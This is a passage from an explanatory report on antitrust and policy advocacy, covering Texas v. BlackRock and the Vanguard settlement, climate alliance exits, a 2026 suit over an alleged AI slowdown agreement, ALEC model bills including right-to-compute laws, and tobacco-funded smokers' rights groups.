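Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In *Claiborne Hardware*, the Supreme Court protected a boycott by citizens seeking equal rights, but it refused to extend that protection in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). There, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held the boycott illegal per se, regardless of its political message, because the lawyers were competitors seeking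 more money for themselves. Investors who avoid an industry on principle fall somewhere between the two cases.

### Texas v. BlackRock

Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, and two more states joined in January 2025. The three managers held shares in nine competing coal producers. Together they owned 25% to 34% of seven of them, and about 8% and 11% of the other two. The states claim that the managers used these holdings to make the producers cut output, and that this raised the price of coal and then of electricity.

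An example shows why a shared owner might want this. Two mines each sell 100 tons at $10 a ton, at a cost of $8 a ton, so each earns $200. If one cuts its output to 80 tons and the price rises to $10.40, it earns $192 and its rival earns $240. A shareholder in the first mine alone would object to the cut, but someone who owned both mines would be $32 better off.

The managers called the states' theories "half-baked and untested", according to Reuters' *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit*. On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle allowed nearly all of the case to proceed in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas). At this stage he had to assume that the states' factual allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the managers did anything wrong.

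The states' claim under Section 7 of the Clayton Act doesn't require an agreement. That section forbids acquiring or using shares in a way that may substantially lessen competition. It exempts people who buy shares solely as an investment, but only if they don't use the shares to reduce competition. The managers said they were passive investors of this kind. Kernodle pointed to their climate pledges, their meetings with coal executives and their votes against directors over climate disclosure, and concluded that the managers had plausibly done "what they publicly said they were going to do".

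The judge found the Sherman Act claim harder and called the question of agreement "a close call". The states had no direct evidence of an agreement. He reasoned that managers who joined a climate initiative made a commitment to the public, and not necessarily to each other. But BlackRock and Vanguard had joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative on the same day, and State Street had followed within weeks. He also thought the managers had a moral motive to conspire, in fighting climate change, and a financial one, in higher coal profits.

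The managers pressed coal companies to disclose the emissions that customers would produce by burning their coal. The states separately claim that each producer could work out from these figures how much its rivals planned to mine. If that is right, a climate disclosure can help competitors coordinate production without meeting in secret.

Kernodle declined to treat the alleged conspiracy as illegal per se. Coal companies that agreed to mine less would automatically be breaking the law, but here investors had allegedly agreed to pressure companies in another industry, and courts had no experience with such a case. The states will therefore have to prove that competition suffered.

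The states' main evidence is that the price of thermal coal, the kind power stations burn, rose by 25.5% between 2019 and 2022 while the listed producers cut output by 19.2%. In the southern Powder River Basin, privately owned producers raised output by 6.1% while the listed ones cut theirs by 18.2%. This is the most interesting part of the states' case because the private companies faced the same prices but didn't have the three managers as shareholders. But it is only one comparison, and the mines may have differed in cost or in how easily they could expand. The managers also point out that output rose when measured from 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand. Kernodle left that dispute for later.

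The financial motive is less obvious than the two-mine example suggests, because big index funds also own utilities and manufacturers, which lose money when coal or electricity becomes more expensive. The moral motive doesn't have this problem, but an investor who sincerely wants coal production to fall towards zero would be an unusual member of a cartel set up to profit from coal.

### The Vanguard settlement and what followed

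Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. It said settling would put "this distraction behind us", according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Says Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). The settlement also restricts Vanguard's conduct for five years, and the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.* summarizes the restrictions. They matter much more than the money to a company that manages more than $10 trillion.

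Vanguard must vote and talk to companies solely in the financial interests of its funds' investors. It may not urge a company to take any particular step to reduce carbon emissions. It must leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a large investor network, and stay out of any group that advocates specific emissions targets or requires climate commitments from its members. It also promised not to sell shares, or threaten to sell them, to make a company change its behavior. That promise isn't limited to climate, so it would also prevent Vanguard from threatening to sell an AI company's shares over safety.

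Columbia Law School argues that the terms largely avoid the question of whether joining a climate alliance can harm competition. This is right as a matter of law, because a settlement sets no precedent. Vanguard had also left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative more than three years earlier, so part of what it conceded required little change. But the settlement shows other managers what a state will accept to end a case, and the terms include staying out of alliances altogether.

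BlackRock and State Street are still defending the suit. BlackRock says coal production fell because demand from power stations fell, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. In March 2026 the two companies asked the judge to remove claims based on what people paid for electricity. Federal antitrust law generally reserves damages for direct buyers, and the companies argued that electricity customers were too far removed from the coal market. The two sides were still arguing about this in May.

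Texas, the leading plaintiff, may withdraw from the case. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, will soon replace Ken Paxton as the state's attorney general. Johnson plans to review all of Paxton's lawsuits and has signaled that he will drop some of the more controversial ones, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026). BlackRock has also regained the favor of the state's Republican leaders since its removal from the restricted list. The other states could continue without Texas.

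### Letters, subpoenas and a congressional inquiry

Most of the antitrust pressure has never reached a judge. Attorneys general can write to a company or group, say that it may be breaking the law, and ask for its internal documents. They don't have to prove anything at that point, and the recipient has to pay lawyers even if nothing is ever proved.

Columbia Law School describes a series of these letters. In August 2025, 23 states demanded documents from the Science Based Targets initiative, a nonprofit that checks companies' emissions goals. In October, five states wrote to three groups working on plastic packaging, and ten states then warned nearly 80 companies that staying involved might make them liable. In January 2026, six states accused Ceres, which organizes investors on climate issues, of possibly coordinating efforts to steer money away from fossil fuels. Florida also subpoenaed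 the Science Based Targets initiative and CDP, which collects companies' environmental data.

Florida sued the proxy advisers Glass Lewis and ISS in November 2025, accusing them of anticompetitive conduct and of deceiving investors, according to *Winter 2026 ESG Investing Quarterly Update* (Goldberg, Mann and Ismael, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation of proxy advisers the same month.

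The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee had been making similar accusations for longer. Its chairman, Jim Jordan, began questioning Climate Action 100+ in December 2022, and the committee subpoenaed BlackRock and State Street a year later. In June 2024 it published an interim report, *Climate Control*, which accused investors and activists of forming a "climate cartel" to force companies to cut emissions. The committee's Democrats replied that the investigation had found no antitrust violation. In July the committee wrote to more than 130 companies, pension funds and other investors about their part in Climate Action 100+. In December it published a second report, which looked at Engine No. 1's campaign at ExxonMobil.

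A congressional committee can collect emails and meeting notes that plaintiffs may then use, and its hearings can embarrass a company in front of clients, but it can't fine anyone or declare conduct illegal. Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission has since investigated the ExxonMobil campaign as well, and warned investors that joining forces to influence a company could bring extra scrutiny.

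### The exits from climate alliances

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was the banks' counterpart to the asset managers' initiative, with a similar pledge covering the emissions they financed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Vanguard leaves the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative |
| February 2024 | State Street, Pimco and JPMorgan's fund business leave Climate Action 100+; BlackRock transfers its membership to its international arm |
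| December 2024 to January 2025 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance |
| January 2025 | BlackRock leaves the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, which suspends its work days later |
| July to August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave the banking alliance |
| October 2025 | The banking alliance closes |
| Early 2026 | The asset managers' initiative relaunches with fewer requirements and no 2050 deadline |

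Vanguard and several members of Climate Action 100+ left before the 2024 election and before Texas sued, so neither event can have caused those exits. Victor Flatt, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, said Kernodle's later ruling gave firms reason to be cautious about joint climate efforts, but most of the big American members had already left by then.

Legal threats had started much earlier, and firms sometimes mentioned them. Vanguard left just after 13 Republican attorneys general asked a federal energy regulator to restrict its purchases of utility shares. BlackRock told clients in January 2025 that its membership had led to legal inquiries from public officials. Many firms also said they would keep their own climate policies after leaving. An antitrust lawyer would advise roughly the same, because antitrust law restricts joint action much more than policies a firm adopts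 by itself.

From 2024, Climate Action 100+ also expected members to press companies to cut emissions, whereas it had previously concentrated on disclosure. State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independence in voting and dealing with companies. This change explains the timing of the February 2024 exits better than any lawsuit does, although BlackRock said the new approach also raised legal problems, particularly in the United States.

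The American banks' departures are harder to explain. Goldman Sachs left a month after Donald Trump's election and nine days after Texas sued the asset managers, and the other five followed within about a month, so the timing doesn't show whether the election or the lawsuit mattered more. State business was a third cause, since Texas let JPMorgan and others underwrite municipal bonds again after they left. Leaving its alliance also helped BlackRock get off the Texas list. The European banks probably had another reason as well, because the alliance offered less protection and prestige once the largest American members had gone.

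Weak returns and changed energy markets may have made these withdrawals easier. Oil and gas shares did well after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while higher interest rates hurt wind and solar developers. That gave investors a reason to buy fewer climate funds and made banks' targets harder to meet. But these market conditions don't explain why six competing banks gave up their membership within five weeks.

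Political and legal pressure therefore seems to be the main reason firms left the American-dominated alliances. The election seems to have sped up the banks' departure, and market conditions seem to have made them regret it less. It is unclear how much of the pressure came from antitrust law in particular. No court had found an alliance illegal when these firms left, so the prospect of investigations and lost business was evidently enough to make them leave.

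### X and its advertisers

A lawsuit by X, Elon Musk's social media company, tests the same theory in an industry unconnected with climate. Many large brands stopped advertising on the platform after Musk bought it in 2022. X sued in August 2024, alleging that the brands had coordinated a boycott through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertisers' initiative that set standards for the content ads appear beside. The initiative was a small nonprofit program that couldn't easily afford to fight the suit, and it closed within days, although X had not won anything in court.

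A federal judge in Texas later dismissed the suit, and X has appealed to the Fifth Circuit. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. They say X is suing because it lost customers to competitors.

If advertisers moved their budgets to other platforms because they disliked what X had become, competition was working as intended. X's better argument is that each advertiser should have decided alone. A joint standard might deprive some advertisers' rivals of a cheaper place to advertise, or make platforms compete less over how they moderate content. But a plaintiff must show such an effect on a market, which it can't do just by showing that it lost revenue.

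The Fifth Circuit also hears appeals from Kernodle's court, so its decision could affect the coal case. The states have an advantage over X because they can point to higher prices and lower output in a recognizable market. A decision for X would worry anyone organizing a joint refusal to buy from a company, including an AI company.

### The AI slowdown suit

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

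A company's public support for a slowdown is not by itself an agreement to carry one out. A statement to the public needn't be a promise to a competitor, by Kernodle's reasoning about climate pledges. The *Noerr* decision also protects companies that jointly ask the government to impose a slowdown, even if the new rules would benefit them commercially.

The subscribers could cite signaling among competitors and actions that make sense only if rivals do the same, both of which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas lists as plus factors. An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to faster rivals. If its chief executive says publicly that it would slow down if the others did, and they then do, a plaintiff can call the statement an offer and the others' slowdown an acceptance. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown happened and left them with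 worse or more expensive chatbots. As direct customers, they would at least avoid the remoteness argument that BlackRock has made about electricity buyers.

Two recent rulings on oil companies show that antitrust claims can turn out differently depending on the details of the alleged conspiracy. A judge in New Mexico let buyers pursue claims that shale producers had conspired to slow their drilling and raise prices, according to Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*. Another judge dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had conspired for decades to delay the move to renewable energy, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit*. An agreement to release fewer AI models looks more like the shale case. An agreement to do less research is less familiar, but it also carries legal risk. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American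 carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled.

A safety motive wouldn't necessarily protect an agreement from an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban that engineers had placed on competitive bidding in their profession. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court said that this argument amounted to an attack on competition itself, which was a matter for Congress. AI companies could make a stronger factual case about danger than the engineers did, but they would face the same legal objection.

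This is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, said that safety work does not need to wait for one. They may both be right about different activities. Companies can probably share a method for testing whether a model helps people make weapons, if each decides for itself what to do with the results. They would need legal protection much more to agree on when to train the next model.

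The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their reluctance is reasonable, because companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to develop their products could also use those discussions to protect their profits or keep out smaller rivals. But guidance only indicates what the federal agencies are likely to challenge, and it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Only an act of Congress could reliably stop a suit like the one private plaintiffs filed in September.

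### A pledge by investors to avoid AI companies

Suppose instead that a group of pension funds and universities pledged not to invest in frontier AI companies. The members don't make AI models, so they wouldn't be competitors agreeing to limit their own output. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, as Kernodle did in the coal case, and ask whether the pledge had raised prices or reduced output. It would have done neither if other investors supplied the money, as Ansar and colleagues would expect.

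The pledge might even be legally safer than keeping the shares and campaigning as a shareholder. The states sued BlackRock and Vanguard as owners of coal companies, alleging that they used their votes and meetings to reduce production. A fund that owns no AI shares has no such holdings to misuse under the Clayton Act. Large shareholders in several AI companies who jointly pressed all of them to slow down would be much closer to the states' theory, even if they cared only about safety.

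The antitrust risk would grow with the signatories' share of whatever the companies needed. A few universities can't deprive an AI company of capital, but the main banks or insurers, which compete with one another for business, might be able to cut off its loans or insurance. Signatories that held stakes in a rival AI company would also find it harder to present the pledge as a political protest. Organizers could reduce the risk by publishing their reasons and letting each institution decide separately, though this would provide less reassurance than a joint pledge.

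## Model-bill networks and their move into AI policy

Texas's law against energy boycotts spread partly because advocacy groups turned it into a model bill, a draft law for legislators in many states to introduce. The best known of these groups, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), now also promotes model bills on AI, including one that would make it harder for a state or city to restrict computing.

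### How a model bill travels

ALEC brings together state legislators, most of them Republicans, with companies and their lobbyists. A legislator submits a draft, and ALEC posts it on its website before the next meeting. A task force of legislators and private-sector members debates and votes on the draft. It becomes official only if the legislators on ALEC's board approve it, and ALEC removes failed drafts from the site, according to the note attached to ALEC's *Ending Rate of Return on Premature Closures Act*.

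A finished model bill has blanks for details such as the name of the state and the official in charge. A legislator can fill these in and introduce the bill without much research, which is attractive in states where legislators work part time and have few staff. The network may also help campaign for the bill. According to the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group that opposes ALEC, Jessica Anderson offered legislators this kind of help at ALEC's December 2022 meeting. Anderson ran Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm, which had ten regional lobbyists. She said it would send experts to brief the legislators' colleagues, attend committee hearings and help with opinion articles. Other legislators and lobbyists amend the bill after it is introduced, so the resulting laws differ from state to state.

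*2022 ALEC Draft Model Policies Focus on the Economy, Energy, Education* (Mortensen, 2022) cites a USA Today report that legislators introduced ALEC models 2,900 times between 2010 and 2018, and that 21% passed. ALEC correctly points out that legislatures still have to consider and approve every bill, and there is nothing wrong with borrowing a good law from another state. The better objection to model bills is that voters, and sometimes other legislators, may not know who wrote them or who paid for the work.

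### Who does what, and who pays

Much of the evidence about the anti-ESG network comes from its opponents, especially the Center for Media and Democracy and Pleiades Strategy, a climate-focused consulting firm. The emails and attendance lists they cite are more reliable than their descriptions of people's motives.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an Austin think tank, was the most important group at the start. *2023 Statehouse Report*, written for Pleiades by Gibson and Sawyer (2023), says the foundation's affiliates claimed a central role in writing SB 13. Jason Isaac ran the foundation's energy program and later defended the law at the American Energy Institute. The Center for Media and Democracy reports that the foundation has received more than $8.9 million since 2004 from Charles Koch's foundation and related funds, as well as money from ExxonMobil, Chevron and the coal company Peabody.

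ALEC gave the bill's promoters an audience of legislators from other states. Most of ALEC's revenue comes from corporate donations and sponsorships, according to Truthout's *ALEC Is Pushing a Bill That Punishes Banks for Divesting*, and its corporate board included Peabody and Koch Industries' lobbying arm. ExxonMobil and its foundation had given ALEC at least $1.7 million, but the company left ALEC in 2018, so those donations are poor evidence of who paid for the anti-ESG campaign.

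The Heritage Foundation and the Heartland Institute, both conservative think tanks, circulated model bills of their own. The State Financial Officers Foundation, which works with treasurers and comptrollers, has encouraged them to support anti-ESG bills and use their existing powers. Todd Russ, who compiled Oklahoma's restricted list, was a member. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, ran publicity campaigns against banks and asset managers. It also joined 13 attorneys general in asking a federal regulator to limit Vanguard's purchases of utility shares, and helped sponsor ALEC's December 2022 meeting.

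The State Financial Officers Foundation's funders are largely unknown. Gibson and Sawyer say that many groups in the network have received substantial sums from organizations controlled by Leonard Leo, a conservative legal activist. They also say that much of the money is hard to trace because it moves through donor-advised funds, which can hide the original donor. Fossil fuel interests are known to have supported several of these groups, but the known donations don't show that a company ordered a particular bill. The donors may have chosen groups that already favored oil and gas.

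### Did Texas copy ALEC?

The Texas governor signed SB 13 in June 2021, before ALEC introduced its draft Energy Discrimination Elimination Act, although Columbia Law School includes SB 13 among laws that appear to follow that draft. ALEC Exposed's *Energy Discrimination Elimination Act* (2021), an archived copy of the draft, gives its date of introduction as July 29. Isaac confirmed the order in an email to ALEC members, quoted by Common Dreams (2021). He told them that the policy drew on ALEC-backed laws against boycotting Israel and "was recently passed in Texas" in a version for fossil fuels.

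The ALEC draft defines a boycott in nearly the same words as Texas's SB 13, including the exception for an "ordinary business purpose". It also repeats an odd clause about energy companies that pledge to exceed legal environmental standards, and two drafters are unlikely to have written it independently. The draft also uses "comptroller", the Texas official's title, for whichever officer a state puts in charge.

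Most of the changes are blanks for local details, such as the timetable for selling shares and the minimum size of a contract. The draft also opens with eight findings, one of which accuses large investment firms of "colluding" against fossil fuel companies. More importantly, it makes the exceptions for fiduciary duty optional. A state that left them out would lack the exemption that pension trustees in Kentucky later relied on.

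ALEC's energy task force unanimously approved the model, but it never became official policy. ABC News, on the Good Morning America website, reported that ALEC had approved it in December 2021. ALEC's *Setting the Record Straight* complained about similar reports and said that a legislator, not ALEC, had submitted the draft. ALEC was right about its formal position, but the text could spread without official approval. According to the Center for Media and Democracy, some legislators who attended the December meeting later sponsored similar bills. Kentucky, Oklahoma, Tennessee and West Virginia passed versions in 2022.

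In December 2022, two ALEC task forces approved a broader successor, the Eliminate Economic Boycotts Act. It covered mining, farming and timber as well as fossil fuels, and included an instruction for legislatures to "insert additional industries if needed", so a state could add AI companies with a few words. ALEC's board rejected the model the following month after the American Bankers Association and state bankers' groups lobbied against it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ALEC board rejects model anti-ESG bill* (2023). An oil and gas producers' group then urged the board to reconsider, as Broad reported in *Fossil fuel producers are urging ALEC*.

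Bankers opposed to the bill won inside ALEC, but that didn't stop it. The Heritage Foundation had its own version, which also covered firearms, and in 2023 Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho and Utah passed five laws between them that resembled the model.

### Why most anti-ESG bills fail

Legislators introduced 482 anti-ESG bills and resolutions from 2021 to mid-2025, and 52 became law (Gibson, Sawyer and Siegel, *2025 Statehouse Report*, 2025). This passage rate of about 11% is roughly half what USA Today found for ALEC model bills in general, although USA Today may have counted amended bills differently.

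| Year | Anti-ESG proposals introduced (Pleiades) | Anti-ESG laws (Pleiades) | Laws for or against ESG (Ballotpedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 165 | 23 | 45 |
| 2024 | 95 | 6 | 34 |
| 2025 | 106 | 11, two still unsigned at the time of the count | 27 |
| 2026 | No figure | No figure | 14 |

Ballotpedia's totals are higher because they include laws that favor ESG and cover more subjects, such as diversity programs. Both series peaked in 2023. In 2026, legislators introduced 174 bills for or against ESG, and the 14 that passed were the fewest since 2021, according to Ballotpedia's *States enact 14 ESG-related bills in 2026* (2026). Thirteen of the 14 restricted ESG or diversity programs, but none was a new energy-boycott law.

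Bankers were among the most effective opponents of anti-ESG bills. Gibson and Sawyer found business lobbyists working against the bills in at least 17 states in 2023. A lobbyist for Arizona's bankers told legislators that one proposal was "probably the most anti-free market bill" they would see that session. In South Dakota, at least seven business associations opposed a boycott bill, and legislators rejected it 12 to 1. Connor Gibson of Pleiades told S&P Global that politicians were especially reluctant to anger business donors in 2024 because it was an election year.

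Pension officials warned legislators that anti-ESG bills could reduce returns by as much as $6 billion over a decade in Texas, $6.7 billion in Indiana and $3.6 billion in Kansas. The Texas bill failed, and Indiana and Kansas softened theirs. In Wyoming, a 2025 bill would have let the attorney general sue financial firms over their ESG policies, and officials said it would cost pensioners $1.16 billion over three years. Legislators removed the penalty (Rives, 2025). The state treasurer, Curt Meier, had opposed the original bill even though he belonged to the State Financial Officers Foundation. These figures were forecasts by people who wanted the bills changed, so they may be too high, but Republican legislators could not easily dismiss these officials as climate activists.

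Local governments objected because they expected to pay more to borrow. The National Association of Counties adopted a policy in July 2024 supporting their freedom to invest and borrow as they choose, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Texas and Oklahoma Anti-ESG Laws Defended Amid Attacks*. Alabama's 2023 law exempted municipal bonds.

Fewer new laws passed after 2023, but the campaign wasn't necessarily losing. By 2025 many of the friendliest legislatures had already restricted pension investments or public contracts, so they had less left to do. Gibson and colleagues also think the Trump administration made state action less urgent. Promoters moved on to other model bills, including one from the Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, that would stop banks from turning away customers over their views or industry. Rives reported that more than two dozen bills in 2025 were based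 on it.

Consumers' Research had more success with a model bill on proxy advisers, which closely resembles the law that Texas passed in 2025. Five states enacted such laws in 2026. According to Ballotpedia's *Special session recap* (2026), federal judges temporarily blocked Kansas and Indiana in June from enforcing theirs against ISS and Glass Lewis because the laws probably violated the First Amendment. A state that copies a law also copies its legal defects, so a plaintiff who defeats one version can use the same argument against the next.

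### The right to compute

Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law in 2025. *Right to compute* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) allows a government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and "narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording comes from strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and governments usually lose under it. For ordinary business regulation, courts normally require only some rational basis.

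The law defines computational resources broadly, as "any tools, technologies, systems, or infrastructure" for computing, processing data or storing it, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. That definition includes a laptop and presumably a data center.

If a Montana county banned large data centers because residents complained about noise, a developer could argue that the county has no compelling interest, or that a less restrictive noise limit would solve the problem. The county would answer that it is regulating land use, not computing, and a court would have to decide whether the law applies. A state agency that required a license to train a large AI model would have a weaker defense, because the license would restrict computing directly.

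The legislature has more freedom than a county or an agency, since one legislature can't ordinarily bind the next. It could regulate AI next year by passing another statute. The law also protects only lawful uses, so it doesn't legalize fraud committed with a computer.

Montana added a modest safety rule to the same act. Anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognized standards, such as the federal AI risk framework. But Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the policy "after deploying the system", so an operator may switch the system on before writing the policy.

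ALEC adopted a Right to Compute Act on August 11, 2025. The act closely tracks Montana's law, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports the idea. As with the energy bill, a state passed the law first and ALEC then offered it to other states. This time the model became official policy within months, probably because no industry had the reasons to object that the banks had. In March 2026 ALEC included it among seven model policies in a toolkit for state legislators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

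New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional right to compute in January 2026. Unlike Montana's statute, it would have bound later legislatures. A separate bill closer to Montana's law went to interim study and did not pass, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, hopes more states will adopt these laws to counter "fear-based narratives" about AI, according to the institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. The James Madison Institute denies that the laws are hands-off, since a government can still act if it has a strong enough reason. Critics told Gizmodo that large corporations could benefit most. They are probably right, because companies that build data centers need permits and face local opposition, while few people have trouble getting permission to own a computer.

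### Conservative disagreements and copying by safety advocates

Conservatives are less united on AI than they were on ESG. In April 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, asked a special session of the legislature to consider an AI Bill of Rights, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Legislators in Republican-led Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah have introduced bills on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found more agreement between the parties that year, along with a shift towards child safety, data centers and consumer protection. Large banks were a convenient common opponent for business conservatives in the oil states and social conservatives, but AI companies seem to divide them, because people who dislike regulation may still worry about what chatbots say to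 children.

Data centers have also become less popular with legislators. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that the share of data center bills that would create or increase incentives had fallen from about 32% to 11%. ALEC is promoting its model bill on computing as many states become more willing to restrict the industry.

Some in the technology industry prefer to choose which regulations spread. In *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation*, on a technology trade association's website, Wham (2026) recommended Nebraska's chatbot law to other states. A company that expects to be regulated somewhere has good reason to promote the version it can most easily comply with.

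Supporters of AI safety rules also copy laws from other states. Illinois modeled its 2026 law on bills in California and New York, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. A Massachusetts bill reproduces California's text, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. California's law requires developers to document how they manage the risk of incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

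Anyone who objects to ALEC simply because it circulates ready-made bills would also have to object to AI safety bills based on California's approach. A fairer question is whether the public can find out who promotes a bill and who pays them, and safety groups should have to answer it too. Most of the other safety bills add their own provisions to California's approach, and AI companies can use those differences to argue for a single federal law.

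## Smokers' rights groups, the accommodation campaign and tobacco divestment

Tobacco companies have often relied on others to argue for them. They organized smokers to oppose smoking bans, warned restaurant owners that bans would ruin their business, and told pension trustees that their duty was to seek high returns. Outsiders can trace who paid for much of this because US lawsuits, mostly in the 1990s, forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, now publicly searchable online.

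The documents are limited as evidence because executives tend to report their own projects as successes. Much of the research also relies on Philip Morris files, so other companies may have done more than the published studies suggest.

### How the companies organized smokers

By the 1970s, tobacco companies saw the declining social acceptability of smoking as their most serious problem. They also knew the public didn't trust them, so in the late 1980s R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris began organizing smokers in large numbers.

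R.J. Reynolds set up local groups and a field network it called the "Partisan Movement". According to *Smokers Rights Groups*, an entry in SourceWatch, the Center for Media and Democracy's online encyclopedia, the company recruited smokers and its own employees, along with retailers, growers and advertisers who made money from cigarettes. In August 1989, The Christian Science Monitor's *The Tobacco Industry's Smoke Screen* reported that the company was also sending smokers a free newsletter with "action alerts" about issues in their states. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, offered a kit with talking points, draft letters and preprinted postcards to send to officials. Philip Morris supplied local newspapers with pro-tobacco editorials.

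These materials made it easy for smokers to take part, since signing a postcard takes much less effort than following a city council's agenda and writing a letter. Some signers were presumably angry about the proposals, but a council member who received 200 postcards couldn't tell how many of the senders would have written without a company's help.

The groups were not always open about their backing. The Monitor reported that the industry had created the Smokers' Rights Alliance to coordinate R.J. Reynolds's local groups, but the alliance described itself as a nonprofit with "limited resources" from dues and private donations. SourceWatch's *Burson-Marsteller and the National Smokers Alliance* reports that in 1990 the Tobacco Institute's spokeswoman, Brennan Dawson, asked whether smokers' groups that the institute funded and brought to Washington would be "viewed as an arm of the tobacco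 industry".

Philip Morris took that risk in 1993, when it paid the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller to set up the National Smokers Alliance. The firm recruited members through newspaper advertisements, telephone calls and paid canvassers. At its peak the alliance claimed about three million members, or roughly one in sixteen American smokers. That figure is a poor guide to how many were active, because people on a mailing list may not be committed, and members' dues seem to have covered only a small part of the budget.

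A California election was a better test of the alliance's influence. In 1994 the alliance helped collect signatures for a ballot measure that would have replaced hundreds of strong local smoking ordinances with a weaker state law. Voters rejected the measure by more than two to one, even though the tobacco companies vastly outspent their opponents. Smokers may well have liked it, but they were only about a fifth of California's adults, and the campaign evidently persuaded too few nonsmokers.

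Sir Christopher Foxley-Norris, a retired air force commander, founded Britain's best-known group, FOREST (the Freedom Organisation for the Right to Enjoy Smoking Tobacco), in 1979. FOREST acknowledges that tobacco companies provide most of its money, so it fits the definition of a front group less well than the American alliances do. Newer groups often campaign for vaping too. Tobacco Tactics' *Lobby Groups* reports that the Consumer Choice Center, which has received money from the four largest multinational tobacco companies, set up and funded the World Vapers Alliance. Factasia, a Hong Kong group formed in 2013 to represent smokers' rights, says it does not speak for the industry.

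### Did the groups speak for smokers?

Many smokers sincerely opposed the bans. They were buying a legal product, often after becoming addicted to it as teenagers, and officials were raising its price and telling them to use it outside. Denormalization also stigmatized them, and that stigma may push some people to quit but can lead others to hide their smoking from a doctor.

Smokers also had few other organizations to join. *Introducing oral tobacco for tobacco harm reduction* observes that smokers almost never help make policy on tobacco addiction, whereas people with diabetes or cystic fibrosis are much better organized. It attributes this partly to smokers' ambivalence, since they usually know they are dependent but often like to see themselves as free.

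The companies filled this gap selectively. An independent smokers' organization might have demanded free treatment for people who wanted to quit, or compensation for what the companies had hidden about addiction. Groups that depended on tobacco money concentrated on smoking restrictions instead. Whether such a group ever demands something its funder would dislike is probably a better test of its independence than whether its members are sincere.

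### Recruiting restaurants and hotels

The companies at first opposed even separate sections for smokers, and in 1978 they defeated a California proposal to require them. About ten years later, the Tobacco Institute considered accepting weak restrictions, hoping to avoid strict ones. It decided against the plan, which it called "Operation Downunder", because it feared drawing attention to smoking in public places. Philip Morris disagreed and in 1989 started its own accommodation campaign, which promoted shared smoking and non-smoking space as an alternative to bans.

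Philip Morris first tried the campaign in Pittsburgh, which had just restricted smoking in public places. It rented 50 billboards and recruited about 100 restaurants. Participating restaurants could display a red and green sign, similar to a yin-yang symbol, that welcomed both smokers and nonsmokers. The program cost $2–4 million, or at least $20,000 per restaurant, which makes sense only if the company was testing a message for use elsewhere. An executive, Guy Smith, was pleased that the campaign had flustered anti-smoking groups "because it is so difficult to criticize".

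The accommodation campaign's message was appealing because it sounded like good manners, but it was about customers and left out the staff, who spent whole shifts in smoky bars where a customer might spend an hour.

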